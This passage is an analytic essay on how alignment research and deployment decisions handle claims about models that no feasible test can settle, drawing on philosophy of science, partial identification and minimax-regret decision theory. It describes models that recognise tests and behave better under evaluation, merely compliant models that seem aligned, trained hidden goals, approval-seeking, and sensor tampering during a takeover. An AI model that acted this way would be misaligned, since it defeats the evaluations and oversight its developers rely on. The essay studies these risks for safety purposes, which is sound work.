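The claim that untestable differences should play no part in decisions runs into trouble when a model is used far more often than anyone can test it. Suppose one model never fails and another fails on one query in a billion, at random. The probability that the second model passes a million tests is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999

Someone who began by assigning a 50 percent probability to the model being flawed would lower it only slightly, to 49.975 percent. Yet if the model is flawed and people use it ten billion times, they should expect ten failures. The chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

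The two models are practically indistinguishable before release but easy to tell apart afterwards. The developer can wait for a failure and then repair the model if the failure is only a garbled sentence, but evidence that comes from a disaster arrives too late to be useful.

A sensible decision depends on how probable the flaw is and how much harm it would do. If the developer puts the probability of the flaw at only 1 percent, the expected number of failures is 0.1. If each failure would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million, and a safeguard that prevents the failures for $1 million is worth buying. The million tests hardly affect this calculation, but the developer would have no reason to make it if the two models did not differ.

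The example assumes that failures are independent and equally common in tests and in use. A model that recognises tests could fail much more often in use, and an attacker could also raise the failure rate by searching for inputs that cause failures.

There is still a good argument for being strict about untestable claims. For any safeguard, someone can imagine a hidden flaw that it would prevent and another that it would trigger. If all these imagined flaws counted equally, they would give no guidance on whether to use the safeguard. Laudan criticized many arguments from underdetermination for a similar mistake, treating every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable.

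*Underdetermination in Science* describes two signs, proposed by Laudan and Leplin, that a rival theory is artificial. The theory is parasitic if it takes all its explanations and predictions from the theory it opposes, and superfluous if whatever it adds has no empirical consequences. "This model is safe except on one unknown input" looks parasitic, because it relies on the description of a safe model for almost everything. But it isn't superfluous, since the exception would have consequences if someone entered that input. The claim deserves attention only if there is a reason to expect such an exception, such as training that rewarded approval as well as honesty.

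A narrower rule avoids the problem of rare failures. If the truth of a claim makes no difference to anything that could happen, the claim should play no part in a decision. Unlike the original premise, this rule doesn't justify ignoring a difference just because no feasible experiment can detect it.

### Explanations as tools

The most radical defence of dropping undetectable differences is that they aren't differences at all. The logical positivists held that two theories have the same meaning if no observation could distinguish them. In *Uniqueness*, the philosopher John Norton defends the related position that factual disagreements between theories must either show up in the evidence or fall outside empirical science. On this view, anyone who claims that two descriptions differ should be able to name an observation that would come out differently.

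Méloux and colleagues suggest a more modest, pragmatic version, in which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. For example, an engineer who wants a model to stop repeating private phone numbers may find two circuits and be able to fix the problem by editing either one, without harming anything else. The engineer can choose either circuit and spend time checking the repair instead of finding out which circuit is "real".

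Under the pragmatic view, researchers must also say what they want an explanation for. According to Méloux and colleagues, doing so resolves the dispute about interpretability illusions.

This approach is persuasive when researchers can check an explanation under the conditions in which they will rely on it. An engineer who has tested a repair only on English text doesn't know whether it also works in French, where the two circuits may give different answers. Someone who needs reliable predictions about situations nobody can test has the same reason as a realist to ask what the model is actually doing.

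### Structure as a guide to new situations

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires knowing how a network computes its answers, because networks that perform equally well in training can compute their answers differently and therefore behave differently on new inputs. Developers shape a model's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing its training data, and the data may not determine which computation the model learns.

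Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that early steam engines also came from tinkering, but engineers needed a theory of heat after pushing them to extreme pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents. They also note that physicists could study the interior of a star through its effects on what they observed, even though the astronomer Arthur Eddington thought it seemed less accessible than any other part of the universe. These comparisons are encouraging, but they don't show that anyone can understand large networks well enough, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

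This argument gives researchers a reason to study structures that affect behaviour, but it doesn't imply that every structural difference matters. If two networks with fixed weights give different outputs for the same input, their computations must differ. But different computations can also produce the same output for every input, as when two programs sort a list by different methods.

A philosophical realist holds that a difference can be real even if it never affects anything we could observe. John Earman's cosmological example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a good case for this view. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even observers who lived forever couldn't tell apart, because the relevant evidence would never reach them. It seems natural to think that our universe has one of these shapes, whether or not anyone can find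 out which. But the example supports only the claim that the difference is real, and doesn't give anyone a reason to act differently.

### One theory in two notations

Some apparent rivals may be the same theory. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics as incompatible theories that make identical predictions. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k illustrates both. The Lagrangian version uses the weight's position x and velocity v, and takes the difference between its energy of motion and the energy stored in the spring:

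L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The standard rule for turning L into an equation of motion gives

rate of change of mv = −kx

The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum p, and adds the two energies:

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

Its rules give two equations:

rate of change of x = p/m

rate of change of p = −kx

The first of these means that p = mv, and substituting this into the second gives the Lagrangian equation. Since anyone can translate between the two versions without losing anything, many people would regard them as two notations for one theory, with no difference between them for experiments to detect.

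Norton has argued that when someone can easily prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, they are probably versions of the same theory. As Frost-Arnold and Magnus reconstruct the argument, such a proof is possible only if the theories have similar structures. In that case, either one theory contains something unnecessary or each can be translated into the other.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that treating rival theories as identical usually requires more than translating one into the other. In 1905 Einstein considered a magnet and a wire moving past each other. Maxwell's theory explained the resulting current one way if the magnet moved and another way if the wire moved, but the current was the same. Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation, which required him to deny that absolute motion exists. Galileo would have held that one of the objects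 was really moving, even if no local observation could reveal which.

Denying that something undetectable exists can turn out to be a mistake. Frost-Arnold and Magnus imagine someone adding an undetectable dragon in a garage to standard particle physics. The addition seems empty, but it would make a difference if someone later invented a dragon detector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* also warn that scientists may not always be able to rewrite two rival theories as one without the surplus parts.

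Theories with exactly the same observable consequences are less troubling on John Worrall's view. In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, he argues that they must also agree on much that is clearly theoretical. As a structural realist, he doesn't think we could know of any difference between them.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus offer two considerations instead of a rule. Scientists shouldn't treat rival theories as identical if there is reason to expect that future observations will distinguish them, or if the disputed part is useful for developing the theory. The matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication illustrate the value of treating rivals as distinct. If everyone had declared the two accounts equivalent, researchers would have had less reason to look for the structure that Wu and colleagues later found, which explained features of both.

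### Consequences that nobody can check in advance

The case for dropping an undetectable difference between rival descriptions of a model depends mostly on whether they agree about everything that could happen, or only about what someone can check beforehand. Dropping the difference is harmless if they agree about everything, but otherwise people may discover it by relying on the wrong description.

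Deciding whether two models really differ has to take into account changes to the models as well as new inputs. Two networks that multiply their input by ab give the same outputs if one has a = b = 1 and the other has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Now suppose a developer trains both to multiply by 2 instead, using the loss (ab − 2)² and a step size of 0.001. After one step, the first network multiplies by about 1.004 and the second by about 1.2. This difference matters to the developer, but not to a customer who uses only the original networks.

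The same distinction applies to the five disputed properties. Whether the one-weight example is singular or just flat makes almost no difference to a learner with 10¹² samples, but it would matter to one with far more than 10¹⁶. A complete addition table and a rule for addition always give the same sums, but a rule with a few stored exceptions gives wrong answers on those inputs. Two circuits that are each sufficient for a behaviour may not be competing explanations of it, but anyone who wants to remove the behaviour by deleting one needs to know about the other. In the vault example, the two mechanisms produce the same camera images, but the diamond is there in only one case.

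Aligned and merely compliant models may behave the same way in every test and then act differently once people depend on them, so developers can't dismiss the difference just because their tests don't reveal it. The difference wouldn't matter for safety if a compliant model would behave exactly like an aligned one in every situation, and after any further training. But to know that it would, a developer would need evidence about the situations the tests leave out.

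## How alignment research can treat such claims

Researchers who can't settle a question about a network's structure still have to decide what to write about it, and developers still have to decide whether to release the network. They can choose among several policies and combine most of them.

### Stating access, scale and assumptions

The easiest policy is to include the limits of the evidence in the claim. A researcher can write "with up to 10¹² samples, a learner near this minimum behaves as if it were singular" instead of "this minimum is singular". The longer claim is true of the one-weight network with c = 10⁻⁴, although the shorter one is false. "The model has no hidden aim" could become "two people with access to the weights searched for two weeks and found no hidden aim, using methods that had found hidden aims in eight of ten models trained to have them". Readers need that success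 rate to judge how strongly the search suggests that the model has no hidden aim.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. For example, if changing some of a model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, those activations influence refusal under the tested conditions. The researcher can't conclude that they are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the mechanism will work against new attacks.

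Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. Few papers stated exactly what they were estimating, so Joshi and colleagues had to judge the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Their figure therefore measures loose wording and doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

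Limited claims are longer and less striking, and people who repeat them may drop the limits. They can also be true but useless. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it learns little from "the model behaves well in tests it can recognise".

### Reporting what the rivals share

Another policy is to report every description that fits the evidence, or only what they all have in common. Economists have a well-developed version of this called partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions confine it to a set smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, presents partial identification to philosophers as a way to deal with underdetermination.

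Missing data are the standard example. Suppose graders read a very large random sample of a model's conversations. They can classify 90 percent of them, and 2 percent of those are harmful. If u is the unknown share of harmful conversations among the rest, then

harm rate = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the harm rate is between 1.8 and 11.8 percent. Reading more conversations won't narrow this range, because graders won't be able to classify some of the new ones either. Many researchers would assume that the unclassified conversations resemble the others and report 2 percent. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible outside ideal experiments. This one would be especially doubtful if the model's evasive answers were what made conversations hard to classify.

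A weaker assumption might be that unclassified conversations are at most five times as likely to be harmful as classified ones. Then u is at most 0.1 and the harm rate is at most 2.8 percent. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility," stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. Reporting the range under each assumption lets readers choose which assumptions to accept.

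The shared part can be too small to be useful. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits for identifying the indirect object shared only 11 edges. The statistician William Cochran gave up on a similar method for surveys because the results were too imprecise. Manski's reply to this kind of complaint is that researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like.

How far researchers need to narrow the class depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two groups requires knowing a representation only up to an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift. Steering a model may require finding the subspace that holds a concept, while editing its knowledge may require separating the individual coordinates. They present this as a research programme, and nobody has yet established the minimum knowledge needed for each task.

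Statisticians have a related idea, the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman described in 2001. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression, and often many of the resulting models predict almost equally well but suggest different causes. One response is to study all the near-best models and report the range of each variable's importance across them.

Like underspecification, the Rashomon effect concerns many models that fit the same data, not many descriptions of one model. It matters when developers retrain a network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the new network may reach the same loss in a different way. If a property varies among near-best networks, researchers can establish whether a particular network has it only by examining that network.

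### Varying the analysis

Circuits can change greatly with an analyst's choices, so researchers can run many reasonable analyses and publish the range of results. Mahale proposes a rule for companies that use circuits to meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The company would list every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and use a published program to turn each result into a statement. At a tolerance of 20 percent, at least 80 percent of the analyses would have to produce the same statement.

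Mahale's circuits for GPT-2 small failed this test by a wide margin. Agreement was only 72.9 percent even for the vaguest kind of statement, which had just two possible versions. With the performance measure, the most influential choice, held fixed, 59.4 percent of pairs of analyses still disagreed about the more detailed statement.

Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But a company could pass by listing only a few similar analyses or by claiming almost nothing. The analyses could also all agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken assumption.

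Some of the spread comes from chance, which better statistics can reduce. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey. It recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap, along with the mean and variance of their errors. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a search method called CEAP on random subsets of 1,000 examples. CEAP's circuits were more stable than those from an established method and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well, so the instability came partly from the older method. But different sentence templates activated distinct circuits, so researchers shouldn't treat variation between templates as noise.

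Researchers who test many hypotheses about circuits also need to correct for chance results. If 160 hypotheses are all false and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about eight will look significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran 160 tests of their circuits' performance and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent. After the correction, 38 results were significant.

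### Judging explanations by a task

Researchers can also ask which explanation helps with a task they fixed in advance, and leave open which one is true. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal. It uses complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

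Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, did no better than this method, despite years of research on them.

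Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field. They want researchers to name a decision that their findings would change, test the change themselves, and compare it with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They don't ask all research to be useful immediately. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of the submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

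This policy's main weakness for underdetermined claims is that two rivals can do equally well on the proxy task but differ where it matters. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet audit, the 8 percent could be misbehaviour that the model had avoided because it recognised the tests, or the subtraction could have damaged the model. Google DeepMind names this as a core difficulty. Subtracting other directions of the same size would be a useful control, but choosing between the two explanations requires answering a question about mechanism, which the pragmatic approach was supposed to avoid.

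A proxy can also become misleading as people optimize for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends checking regularly for such failures. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but objects that these checks are only a good habit, and that nobody has a reliable method for detecting when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and results for long, because researchers will come to care only about the results.

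*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of full understanding, arguing that understanding is most valuable when hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to tell apart by behaviour. A commenter replied that no person could absorb all the detail in a large model, and that a less complete explanation could miss structure that would invalidate it. In a related argument about how science advances, one reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their discoveries would be good for, and another answered that most progress comes in small steps.

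Some proxy tasks measure understanding directly. In one exercise that Google DeepMind describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Success is strong evidence that the method can find planted goals. It is still unclear whether the method can find goals that arise by accident, because planted goals may be easier to find.

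### Making the rivals come apart

Researchers may be able to create a difference that a test can detect. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet on two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. For a network, better data may serve the same purpose. If the happy reviews in a dataset are all about films and the angry ones are all about restaurants, no analysis of that data can show whether a direction represents mood or subject. Adding angry film reviews and happy restaurant reviews would make it possible to distinguish the two.

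Rewording a test can also reveal that a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro's small language model, trained to switch between two answers when its instructions announced a test, was right every time with the original wording. With 2,880 reworded announcements, it was right only 15.9 percent of the time and gave neither answer in two thirds of cases. These errors would have alerted a tester, but a more capable model that understood every version could still escape notice.

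Developers can also change the training by including questions that evaluators tend to get wrong and rewarding the true answer. A model that answers honestly then gets a lower loss than one that says what evaluators will approve of. But the model might instead learn to say what the people who check the evaluators will approve of.

A different architecture can make structure easier to find. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports on networks trained to have sparse circuits. Researchers could explain some of their behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the best-known circuit for identifying indirect objects has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But the sparse networks were new ones, and the method can't itself scale to the largest models. An explanation of a sparse network isn't evidence about an ordinary one unless someone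 shows that the two work alike.

If two mechanisms remain indistinguishable, developers can fall back on making sensors harder to fool, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested. Investigators could then reject any plan with avoidable suspicious features. ARC worries that a successful takeover could erase whatever the sensors had recorded, and that safety would depend on the defenders always being stronger than systems that would tamper if they could.

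All these changes cost money and may make the model less capable. They also produce a different model, so developers have to repeat any earlier tests whose results might have changed.

### Deciding without an answer

Manski objects to the common assumption that a scientist must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. A person can make a sensible decision while several remain possible. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a model is safe. Deploying an unsafe model would cause $100 million of harm, and holding the model back would cost $10 million in lost benefits whether it is safe or not. Regret is the loss from an action minus the loss from the best action in the same situation. In millions of dollars:

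| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if unsafe | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected loss is 100p from deploying and 10 from holding back, so holding back is better if p is above 10 percent. Two researchers who put p at 20 and 60 percent should both hold the model back, and two who put it at 1 and 5 percent should both deploy it. The unanswered question affects the decision only if reasonable estimates of p fall on both sides of 10 percent.

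The table also shows how much an answer would be worth. At p = 10 percent, both actions have an expected loss of $10 million. With a perfect test, the developer would hold back only unsafe models and expect to lose $1 million, so the test would be worth up to $9 million. Suppose instead that the model only recommends films and an unsafe version would cause $5 million of harm. Deploying then costs less than holding back whether or not the model is safe, so a perfect test would be worth nothing.

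Calculating expected loss requires a value for p, the probability that the model is unsafe, which has to come from evidence such as how often similar training has produced unsafe models. Researchers can help by publishing the threshold at which the decision changes, since people who disagree about p may still agree on whether it is above, say, 10 percent.

The other two rules don't use p. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to pick the action with the smallest worst loss. Minimax regret, which Manski favours, is to pick the one with the smallest maximum regret. In the table, that action is holding the model back under both rules, even if the chance that the model is unsafe is one in a billion. The rules can give different answers when holding the model back is expensive. Suppose the model would speed up medical treatment, so that holding it back costs $60 million. The worst loss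 is still smaller for holding back (60 against 100), but the largest regret is now smaller for deploying (40 against 60).

Under minimax regret, the best choice is often a mixture of deploying and withholding a model. If harms and benefits are proportional to the number of users, deploying the model in the table to 10 percent of them reduces the largest regret from 10 to 9. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), minimax-regret rules often have to be randomized when the evidence leaves a wide range of possibilities. A gradual release has a similar effect and also produces new evidence, but it offers little protection against a disaster that a single user could cause.

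*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) works out how a decision maker following this rule should use an experiment whose results may not carry over to the real setting. If the possible gap between the experimental and real results is small, the decision maker should follow the experiment. As the possible gap grows, the decision should depend less on the experiment, and if the gap is large enough, the decision maker should ignore it. For a model that can recognise tests, the gap may be so large that even a perfect score shouldn't affect the decision.

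### Rivals that no one can rule out

One objection to worst-case reasoning is that, for any model, someone can describe an alternative that passes every feasible test and then causes a catastrophe. If developers had to rule out every such alternative, they could never release a model, or even a small update to one.

Worst-case reasoning wouldn't favour caution, because holding a model back also has imaginable worst cases, such as a pandemic that the model would have prevented. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, when both options could turn out arbitrarily badly, every decision rule typically counts as optimal by the worst-case standard.

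To use worst-case reasoning, people have to limit the set to rivals they have some reason to expect, for instance because someone has built an example or similar models have behaved that way. In Manski's terms, each exclusion is an assumption that makes the conclusion stronger but less credible. A developer who excludes models that recognise tests makes a very strong assumption, given what happened with Sonnet 4.5.

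Developers can also limit the harm an unsafe model could do, instead of narrowing the set of rivals. Suppose restrictions on the model cost $1 million and reduce the harm from an unsafe model from $100 million to $5 million. Deploying it with the restrictions then costs $1 million if it is safe and $6 million if it isn't. Both are less than the $10 million cost of holding the model back, so the choice between the two doesn't depend on whether the model is safe. This is probably the best option when available, but it requires confidence that the restrictions will work against an unsafe model.

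### The burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers can't prove that a model is aligned, because no method can be sound, general and fast at once, and critics usually can't prove that it is misaligned before something goes wrong. When the evidence can't settle the question, the decision therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof.

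Manski and Tetenov criticized medical trials for a similar reason. By convention, a trial allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a new treatment differs from the old one, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a real difference. The theory behind the tests doesn't justify these numbers, and they stay the same however much harm each mistake would do. A safety case should set its standard according to the stakes. In the table, the developer would have to show that the model is less than 10 percent likely to be unsafe. If an unsafe model could cause $10 billion of harm, the threshold would be 0.1 percent.

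There are good reasons to put most of the burden of proof on the developer, who has the weights and training records and can produce evidence more easily than anyone else. The developer also profits from the release, while other people bear much of the risk. Mahale's rule does this by requiring a company that files an explanation to show that the explanation holds up under other reasonable analyses. But according to Orgad and colleagues, credibly showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public.

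Critics should bear some of the burden too, or they could block any release by imagining a new rival. A fair division might require a critic to explain how training could have produced the rival before the developer must test for it, limit how often it could cause harm, or add a safeguard. This works only if critics have enough access to find real problems. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of, so developers would still need to monitor the model after release and be able to withdraw it.

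### A procedure for researchers

A researcher who meets a claim that no feasible experiment seems able to settle could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the rival descriptions and look for something that could happen under one but not the other, including after further training. If there is nothing, treat them as equivalent for practical purposes.
2. State the access, data, computation and numerical precision available, and the date.
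3. Look for an affordable test that nobody has run. Try it first on networks where the answer is known, to make sure that it can detect the difference.
4. If no such test exists, estimate what one would require, and consider whether new data, training or architecture would make the difference easier to detect.
5. Report what the remaining descriptions have in common, how much the results vary between reasonable analyses, and which assumptions would narrow the possibilities.
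6. List the available actions and their costs under each description. If one action is best under all of them, recommend it and stop.
7. Otherwise, publish the probability at which the best action changes, and look for a safeguard that would make the choice less dependent on the answer.
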